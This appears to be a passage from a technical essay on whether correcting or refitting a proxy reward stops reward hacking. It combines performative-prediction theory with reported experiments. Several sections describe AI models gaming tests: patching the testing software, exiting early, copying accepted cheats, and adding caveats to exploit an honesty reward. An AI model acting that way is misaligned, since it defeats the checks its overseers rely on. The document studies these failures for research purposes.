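The abrupt switch at θ = 1/2 is the only kind of jump that directly contradicts the sensitivity assumption. Penalties of 0.499 and 0.501 differ by 0.002 but produce hack rates that differ by 1, a ratio of 500. The ratio grows without limit as the two penalties approach the threshold, so no value of ε is large enough.

Such jumps are normal in theory. Xu proved that the best policy can switch under an arbitrarily small change in reward wherever two actions tie. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives perhaps the simplest case, an agent on a line whose reward is its position x multiplied by a constant c. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if it is negative. Changing c from 0.01 to −0.01 therefore reverses the best policy, although the larger change from 5 to 4 has no effect on it.

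The jumps occur at isolated points, so their effect depends on their location and direction. Suppose the hack rate is 20 percent for penalties below 1/2 and 10 percent for penalties above. The map has a jump, so the theorem does not apply, but refitting still converges. A penalty that starts at 0.60 moves to 0.10 and then to 0.20, where it stays. In the penalty model, refitting cycles because it moves θ from each side of the jump to the other. If the hack rate were instead 10 percent below the threshold and 90 percent above it, there would be two stable points, and the starting value would determine which one refitting reached.

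An entropy bonus removes the jumps but may leave the response too steep for retraining to converge. Under Xu's bound, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a bonus of strength α, changing every reward by at most δ changes the probability of any set of actions in a given state by at most 5δ/α. If α is 0.1, a reward revision of 0.01 could still shift half of the probability. In the penalty model, k equals 1/α, so convergence requires α to be above 0.25, which is half the exploit's advantage.

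Stopping training early has a similar effect. In the earlier example of a fixed-length run, cutting the exploit's bonus by two fifths lowered the hack rate from 95 to 5 percent. The hack rate falls without a jump, but it changes by about 2.25 for each unit of change in the proxy. If designers cut the bonus by a share equal to the last hack rate and restarted from the same policy each time, the first refit would cut it by 95 percent. The policy would then hack in about 1 percent of rollouts, the next refit would restore almost the whole bonus, and the hack rate would return to about 95 percent.

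None of the training experiments described so far varied a proxy finely enough to show a jump of this kind. Laidlaw and colleagues came closest, but they doubled the penalty between the setting that left the traffic ramp blocked and the one that cleared it. Karwowski and colleagues found an abrupt switch, but in an environment with only two states. Xu cites perturbation experiments in training with several rewards as support for the theory.

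### Jumps as capability grows

Pan and colleagues found thresholds in model size by comparing different optimizers under one proxy. In the theorem's terms, each network size has its own distribution map, so a jump between sizes breaks the assumption that the map stays the same from one refit to the next. The jump does not determine how sensitive each map is, and both could have low enough sensitivity for refitting to converge.

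*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* gives another example, in which an agent runs on a treadmill and its best policy depends on whether it can outrun the belt. If the agent is much faster than the belt, a small increase in belt speed doesn't change its best policy. If it is only barely faster, the same increase does change it, even though the reward stays the same.

In the penalty model, the guarantee is lost when the proxy rewards the exploit most. While the optimizer cannot carry out the exploit, refitting converges in one round to a penalty of 0, and the designers correctly conclude that they need no penalty. The penalty is still 0 when the optimizer gains the ability, and all the evidence that this proxy was stable came from the old map.

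A threshold in capability can also be indirect evidence of a threshold in the proxy if a crossing caused it. Just below a crossing, a small revision of the proxy can trigger the switch as easily as a small gain in capability. So if the transitions Pan and colleagues observed were crossings, optimizers near the sizes where they occurred should also have been highly sensitive to small changes in the proxy. This does not follow if the transitions were discoveries.

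In practice, designers often make both changes at once. When they refit a reward model, they usually also train the policy for more steps, and may move to a larger model. If hacking then returns, they cannot tell whether the revised proxy or the stronger optimizer caused it unless they also run the old optimizer on the new proxy or the new optimizer on the old proxy.

### Jumps during training

A hack rate that rises steeply within a run poses a different problem, because designers can choose how often to refit. Suppose that the odds of an exploit grow by a factor of 1.25 per step, as in the earlier example, so that the log-odds rise by 0.22. The change between two refits is then at most:

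| Training steps between refits | Largest possible rise in the hack rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percentage points |
| 5 | 27 |
| 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 50 | 99 |

In the same run, a designer who refits every 50 steps may see hacking go from almost nonexistent to almost universal, while one who refits every five steps sees a gradual increase.

Frequent refitting makes each shift smaller, but the original theorem still does not cover the loop. Sensitivity compares the data under two different proxies, but here the data change while the proxy stays the same. The rollouts after five more steps depend on the current proxy and on the policy that earlier proxies produced.

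*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the theory to data that depend on history. In its motivating example, some groups hear about a bank's new rule later than others, so applicants at any moment are responding to a mixture of current and outdated rules. A *transition map* takes the current distribution of data and the newly deployed model and gives the next distribution. The sensitivity assumption now limits the effect of both inputs. If two cases start from different distributions and deploy different models, the next distributions may differ by at most ε times the difference between the starting distributions plus ε times the difference between the models.

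Memory makes the condition for convergence stricter. ε must be below 1/(1 + β/γ), which lowers the limit for squared error from 1 to 1/2. In the paper's example, the data are a single number d, and each round replaces it with 1 + εd + εθ. Refitting sets θ equal to the latest d, so the distance between successive models is multiplied by 2ε each round. With ε = 0.6, it grows by 20 percent per round because past data amplify the response to θ. If the designers held θ fixed until the data settled, a unit change in θ would eventually move the data by ε/(1 − ε), or 1.5.

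An exploit that is taking over a training run violates the assumption about the starting data. If two policies with hack rates of 1 and 2 percent train for five steps on the same proxy, with the odds growing as before, their hack rates rise to about 2.9 and 5.8 percent. The difference between them grows from 1 point to almost 3, whereas under the assumption it should shrink. Near 100 percent, the same five steps would reduce a difference to about a third of its size. The theorem's condition therefore fails early in the takeover, when a correction would be most useful, and can hold only near the end.

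Brown and colleagues also analyzed a slower procedure that waits until the data have nearly settled before refitting the model. Applied to a proxy, this would avoid the unstable phase, but designers would have to let each exploit finish taking over before they corrected it. The outcome would again depend on how the final behavior changes with the proxy. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that when people adapt gradually to a decision rule, how often the decision-maker updates the rule, relative to how fast people adapt, can determine which of two equilibria the process approaches.

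### Recovery from an isolated jump

The best defense of refitting is that a single jump may not matter much. If the optimizer gains a new ability and the new map is also shallow enough, the theorem applies again from that moment. The jump moves the stable point, and refitting then shrinks the distance to it. With a factor of 0.5, a distance of 1 falls below 0.05 after five refits. With a factor of 0.9, this takes 29.

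Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, proved a version of this argument for data that change partly for outside reasons. In round t, the distribution is

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t,

where P_t is a component that the deployed model does not affect and α_t is its share of the data. Each refit brings the model closer to the current stable point by a factor of at most (1 − α_t)εβ/γ. The total excess loss, compared with always using the current stable point, is at most a constant times the initial distance plus the total distance that the stable points travel. If the factor is always at most 0.5, a jump that moves the stable point by one unit adds at most 2L to this bound, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the model. With a factor of 0.9, it adds up to 10L.

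They also simulated a bank that repeatedly refits a credit-scoring rule while some applicants adjust their features in response. When the outside component changed randomly every round, giving it a larger share of the data increased the total excess loss. When it stayed fixed, a larger share reduced that loss because less of the data responded to the rule.

A new capability fits this framework only loosely. Lee and Zrnic let the outside component change but keep the response D fixed, whereas an optimizer that learns a new exploit responds differently to the same proxy. The contraction argument still works round by round if every new map meets the sensitivity condition with some margin.

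The defense also depends on how often jumps occur. Suppose that every jump moves the stable point by one unit in the same direction, which is the worst case. In the long run, the proxy's distance from the stable point just before the next jump is:

| Refits between jumps | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 4.26 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.54 |
| 30 | practically 0 | 0.04 |

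When a jump comes every five rounds, fast refitting keeps up but slow refitting never does. There is some reason to worry that jumps will be frequent, because when Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploit in two of their runs, another replaced it within 10 to 20 steps.

Jumps caused by refitting are a more basic problem because they are not isolated. In the penalty model, every refit carries θ across the threshold and causes the next jump. Waiting for the contraction to resume doesn't help, because there is no stable point to approach. The defense works when an occasional gain in capability is followed by a shallow response, but fails when the new response is too steep. In the penalty model, the ability to exploit arrives only once, but the response that follows is too steep, so refitting cycles forever.

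### Smaller corrections and older data

Plain refitting uses only the latest data, which may contribute to the cycle. Designers could instead move the penalty only a third of the way toward each new hack rate. With k = 8, this removes the cycle, and the penalty goes from 0.60 to 0.503 to 0.500. With an abrupt switch, it only narrows the penalty's swings, which then run between 0.4 and 0.6, while the hack rate still alternates between 100 percent and zero.

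Another option is to make the loss more strongly convex by adding a term that favors small penalties. This raises γ and can always bring εβ/γ below 1, but it also moves the stable point. With k = 8 and an added term of 1.5θ², refitting converges to a penalty of about 0.32 and a hack rate of about 81 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent at the original stable point.

In general, no method can reliably find a stable point once the response is too steep. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. This holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model. The paper also proves that some cases require exponentially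 many refits, whatever method chooses the next model. These results cover worst cases with many parameters. A simple search finds the stable point when there is a single penalty and the response is continuous, but a reward model has millions of parameters or more.

Including older data in retraining helps to some extent. Khorsandi and colleagues proved that refitting on the average of the last two datasets extends guaranteed convergence by about 15 percent when changes in the data are measured by the χ² divergence. The gain is larger in the penalty model, because the hack rate always moves in the opposite direction to the penalty. Near the stable point, averaging two datasets gives convergence for k below 8 instead of below 4. With an abrupt switch, the exploit still returns every third round. A small share of old data helps even less. If 10 percent of the data come from the previous round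 and the rest from the current one, similar to the mixture Shao and colleagues used, the penalty alternates between 0.1 and 0.9.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removed the sensitivity assumption altogether by changing what counts as stable. Their learner refits on all past data and, at the end, picks at random from the models it has produced. This mixture is nearly stable in the sense that no single fixed model would have had a much lower average loss on the data that the mixture brings about. For a strongly convex loss, the possible improvement after T rounds is at most

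(S²/2γ) × (ln T + 1)/T,

where S is the steepest slope of the loss. In the penalty model this is (ln T + 1)/T, or 0.33 after 10 refits and 0.056 after 100. The first figure is a weak guarantee, because always setting the penalty to 1/2 costs only 0.25 per round.

The proof does not depend on how the data respond to the deployed model. It compares the learner with the best fixed model in hindsight, and standard algorithms can do nearly as well as that model on any sequence of losses, even one chosen to defeat them. However, these algorithms require a convex loss, which again excludes neural reward models when the loss is treated as a function of their weights. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, which would cover the case where policies keep training between refits.

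The result gives a designer only a modest guarantee. In the penalty model with an abrupt switch, refitting on all past data brings the penalty ever closer to 1/2, but the penalty keeps landing on both sides of the threshold. The optimizer therefore exploits fully in about half of the rounds. The sequence still counts as stable because no fixed penalty would have predicted the hack rate better on average.

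A permanent archive of labeled exploits does better in this model, and the formula of Lee and Zrnic shows why. If the archive supplies 60 percent of the data in every round, with each example marked as a hack, the refitted penalty is 0.6 plus 0.4 times the current hack rate. The penalty can never fall below 0.6, so the optimizer does not hack, and with a hack rate of zero the penalty stays at 0.6. The jump at 1/2 still exists, but refitting never reaches it. This protection covers only exploits that designers have labeled, so a new exploit would start with no penalty.

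## What happens when the proxy is corrected after an exploit

The penalty model is an invented example, but researchers corrected real proxies in several experiments. Some policies stabilized after the correction, while others moved to a different exploit. One policy resumed its old exploits soon after the original proxy was restored.

### Four rounds of RLHF

Wolf and colleagues tested iterated RLHF on a language model with 410 million parameters. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a judge picked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, on these choices and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

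The judge was a reward model with 7 billion parameters that stood in for human labelers. Its scores also served as the true reward, so its judgments were correct by definition. Human labelers can be fooled, and a reward model refitted on their mistakes could learn to reward the exploit.

Over-optimization tended to shrink from round to round. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive even at large divergences if every round restarted from the original policy. The gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

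The best results came from training each reward model on the data from all rounds so far, which reached 4,000 instructions by the end. Gao and colleagues found a minimum of about 2,000 comparisons, so the larger amount of data could by itself explain much of that advantage. But runs that used only the latest 1,000 instructions also improved substantially over the first round. Fresh data about the policy's current behavior therefore seems to help even when the amount of data stays the same.

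The choice of starting policy decided whether a run could recover from early hacking:

| Each round starts from | Result |
|---|---|
| The original policy | Most robust, with less over-optimization in later rounds |
| A blend of the last round's starting and final policies | Improved on average, but badly over-optimized seeds did not recover |
| The last round's final policy | Over-optimized again in round 2, and the mean true reward never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4 |

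Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure in the last row to a loss of randomness. After long optimization, the policy's answers vary so little that training has few alternatives to reinforce.

They also concluded that the sensitivity assumption of Perdomo and colleagues generally fails here. Refitting still helped, which can happen even when the theorem does not apply. The experiment is only indirect evidence of convergence, because they tracked rewards instead of the distance between successive reward models, and the optimizer never became more capable from one round to the next.

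### Blocking two exploits out of three

Beigi and colleagues changed the flawed tests mid-run. At about step 180, when their coding model was hacking in 40 percent of its rollouts, they made several copies of it and continued training each with a different reward. They did not tell the model about the change.

Three of the copies had two of the three known exploits blocked, with a different one left open in each. Hacking moved to the exploit that still worked. After 60 more steps, the open exploit appeared in 61 percent of rollouts when it was the object that counts as equal to anything, 54 percent when it was the file that changes the testing software, and 49 percent when it was the early exit. With all three exploits open, the hack rate leveled off near 65 percent, so closing two of them achieved little.

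The model got better at explaining the remaining exploit 12 to 17 steps before it began using the exploit more often. In the original run, roughly 60 steps separated explanation from regular hacking. The warning was probably shorter this time because the model had already learned to look for gaps in the tests.

The remaining exploit accounted for 85 to 91 percent of the hacks in each copy. The other hacks must have passed the flawed tests in a different way, since a hack by definition earns a high proxy reward. Either the patches were incomplete or the tests had further weaknesses.

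Another copy of the model trained on the complete tests, which served as the true reward. Its hack rate fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the flawed tests. Hacking returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps when the model first learned to hack.

### Why the old exploits came back so quickly

The original theorem assumes a fixed map from proxies to data, but here the data also depended on the model's past. After 22 steps on the same flawed tests, the original model hardly hacked, while the experienced one hacked in a quarter of its rollouts.

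The history-dependent version by Brown and colleagues does not cover this case either, because the two models' hack rates were low and similar at first but later diverged widely. A designer looking only at their rollouts would have had trouble telling which model was closer to widespread hacking.

The growth laws for rare exploits suggest that the correction left so much hacking behind because the pressure against an exploit also weakens as it becomes rare. The log-odds of hacking fell by about 2.3 in the first 20 steps on the complete tests, but by only 0.7 in the next 60. The flawed tests could then reinforce the remaining 3 percent as soon as they returned.

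The model's memory is somewhat less mysterious than the comparison between 22 and 164 steps suggests, because the original model spent most of its 164 steps reaching a hack rate of a few percent. Before the original takeover, checkpoints that rarely hacked but could already explain the exploits were hacking widely 20 steps later, so the return to hacking was no faster. Training on the true reward seems to have returned the model to its state just before the takeover, rather than to the beginning of the run.

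The warning signal based on the model's explanations supports this interpretation. It stayed near 0.73 during training on the true reward and fell back to about 0.15, its level in honest models, only in a copy that received random rewards. The researchers did not reintroduce the flawed tests to that copy, so it is unclear whether hacking would have taken longer to return.

Restarting from the original policy removes this kind of memory, which may partly explain why it worked best for Wolf and colleagues. It also restores a map that depends only on the proxy, at least on average over random seeds. However, the policy loses everything useful it learned in the previous round.

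### Repeated patching

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) corrected the proxy after every training iteration. They trained a language model to write strategies for simulated rule systems, such as airline ticketing and drug patents. Many of these were real regulations with later amendments removed. A second model simulated the outcome of each strategy and scored it. The training system turned every successful exploit into a written patch, and strategies that violated a patch received no reward.

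Training continued for 100 iterations in five rule systems. Most reached their highest scores early, but the number of discovered loopholes kept rising until the end. In the drug patent system, the first patch matched a 2003 US law that stopped companies from delaying a generic drug with several 30-month stays. Later patches resembled a 2013 Supreme Court ruling, and then bills that Congress has not passed.

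Liu and colleagues conclude that the cycle of patching and hacking does not converge to stability. The number of loopholes overstates how much was new, though, because many patches banned a particular wording and left the mechanism intact. Later strategies often repeated an old exploit in wording that complied with the patch. The reward also gave extra credit for beating the best previous score and nothing for patched strategies, which pushed the model to keep looking for new ones. Scores leveled off early in most systems, so strategies using later loopholes generally scored no higher than those using early ones.

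When the researchers multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first successful loophole, but it still found most of the historical ones.

Repair went better in some cases where the attacking models did not learn from the reward. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one language model attack a benchmark's tests and another patch them, and checked that an honest solution still passed. They then asked a stronger model to carry out exploits published by others.

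On KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors, these attacks succeeded 62 percent of the time before patching and never from the eighth round onward. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests work on the command line, their success rate fell only from 50 to 39 percent. The KernelBench tasks share one test program, so a patch for one task protects the others. Terminal Bench tasks vary much more, and changing the tests cannot fix some of them. For example, one task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test container this looks the same as ordinary deletion.

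The KernelBench result needed a further correction. To save computation, the researchers had checked each patch against one fixed solution instead of having a model solve the task. The final patches blocked every attack but also rejected every honest solution in the evaluation. After the researchers relaxed two of the defenses, honest solutions passed at about their original rate and the attacks still failed. A hack rate of zero is therefore not enough to show that a repair worked, because a test that rejects every solution would also have a hack rate of zero.

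Thaman also reduced hacking by protecting the grading system and restricting access to files. The exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of solved tasks hardly changed. Neither Thaman nor Zhong and colleagues trained a policy against a repaired version. So repairs can stop existing attacks, but reinforcement learning might still find and amplify a rare exploit that remains.

### A change of behavior without retraining

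Behavior can also switch while both the policy's weights and the tests stay fixed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each programming problem had one wrong test, so the agents could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agents to report an impossible task. In many experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, each labeled as accepted or rejected.

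Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, 94 percent of those who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat reduced later cheating but did not stop it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats (34 percent) also cheated. That rate is well below the rate after an accepted cheat but far above the rate for agents working alone.

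Vaid suggests that the label acts as permission and the program supplies a method. Rejection withdraws the permission, but the model can still see the method. Similarly, the true reward made Beigi and colleagues' model stop hacking, but the model could still explain the exploits.

These experiments have limited bearing on refitting, because nobody refitted a proxy or trained a policy. They do show that the same model can behave very differently on the same tests depending on what it has seen. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those who had not. The figure was 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so most of the effect disappeared with a new conversation. The effect could last longer if developers trained later models on records that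 contain accepted cheats, but Vaid leaves this as an open problem.

The setting also favored cheating, because honest programs could never pass. A team whose honest programs were sometimes accepted might respond less strongly to a cheat.

### Repairs at a large developer

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, gives a rare account of repeated correction in large training runs. In February, the company noticed that a model called Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also exploited a reward for honesty by adding more and more caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint that had not yet learned the behavior, and changed the training environments (the tasks together with their scoring). This reset the policy as well as changing the proxy,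 which should prevent exploits from returning as quickly as Beigi and colleagues observed.

By spring, reward hacks and faulty configurations had started to appear faster than Anthropic could filter or fix them. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors, and returned them to use only after repair. Some flawed environments stayed in use for too long because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

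This is good evidence that repairs can fall behind, but weaker evidence that each repair leads to a new exploit. Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them, so a backlog could grow even if every repair were permanent and the model never became more capable. The published figures do not separate exploits in new environments from exploits that a better model found in old ones.

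Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) write in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that reward hacking is hard to remove from very large training runs and will probably become harder to remove as models get smarter. Anthropic made the same point in a later assessment of security incidents involving its models. These are judgments by people with direct experience of such runs, but neither document measures how the number of available exploits changes with capability.

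### Do exploits run out?

If a proxy has a finite number of exploits and each correction removes one, hacking should eventually stop. But corrections may never eliminate hacking if greater capability keeps making new exploits possible. The size of successive shifts in behavior could help distinguish these cases, though the predictions are less simple than they seem.

Even when the supply of exploits is finite, each shift in behavior need not be smaller than the last. Suppose that a test has three exploits, all of which earn more than honest work, and that designers block whichever one the policy uses. A strong optimizer hacks in nearly every rollout until they block the third, then stops. Its behavior changes completely after each correction, and the last change is as large as the first. Beigi and colleagues found much the same result when they blocked two of three exploits. A learned reward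 model with many small errors should behave differently, because each refit can remove some of the errors and make the next shift smaller. The results of Wolf and colleagues fit this pattern.

If new exploits keep appearing, the shifts never stop for good. The size of each shift depends on how much more reward the new exploit earns than honest work, not on the number of earlier corrections. Long periods without a shift may occur between gains in capability, and designers could mistake them for convergence.

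A few rounds may not be enough to tell the difference. Suppose that a proxy starts with 10 exploits and that every round of repair removes 30 percent of them, after which new ones may appear:

| Rounds of repair | No new exploits | 1.5 new per round | 3 new per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 10 |

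With no new exploits, the number approaches zero, while with 1.5 new exploits per round it approaches 5. In both cases the first four rounds show steady improvement with diminishing gains, as Wolf and colleagues also found. The over-optimization that remained after their fourth round could be heading toward zero or close to a permanent minimum.

The most direct evidence about the effect of attacker capability comes from Zhong and colleagues, who built their patches with a fairly weak model and then attacked them with stronger ones. On KernelBench, the patches stopped every attack by two stronger models. On Terminal Bench, where the tasks were more varied, a stronger model without hints still succeeded in 17 percent of attempts, down from 39 percent. A more capable attacker can therefore find new exploits after a patch, but does not always.

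The KernelBench result also depended on giving the weak attacker the tests' source code and sharing patches between tasks. Without either advantage, the attacker ran out of exploits after two rounds, and the procedure classified the test as robust even though two stronger models could still exploit it. Published exploits still worked 52 percent of the time for one of them. The other, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded exactly as often as before any patching, 44 percent of the time with hints and 61 percent without.

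The experiments suggest that exploits can run out when the tests are narrow and the optimizer stays the same. New exploits are more likely to keep appearing when developers keep adding environments or improving the model. In that case, the argument that refitting recovers from an isolated jump depends on repairs finishing before the next exploit appears.

Researchers could test this by repairing a proxy until a fixed optimizer stops hacking it, training a more capable policy on the repaired proxy, and repeating both steps. If hacking returned after each gain in capability and the shifts did not get smaller, that would be strong evidence of a continuing supply of exploits. Each round would have to start from a policy that had never trained on the earlier proxies, or an exploit learned in an earlier round could look like a new one.
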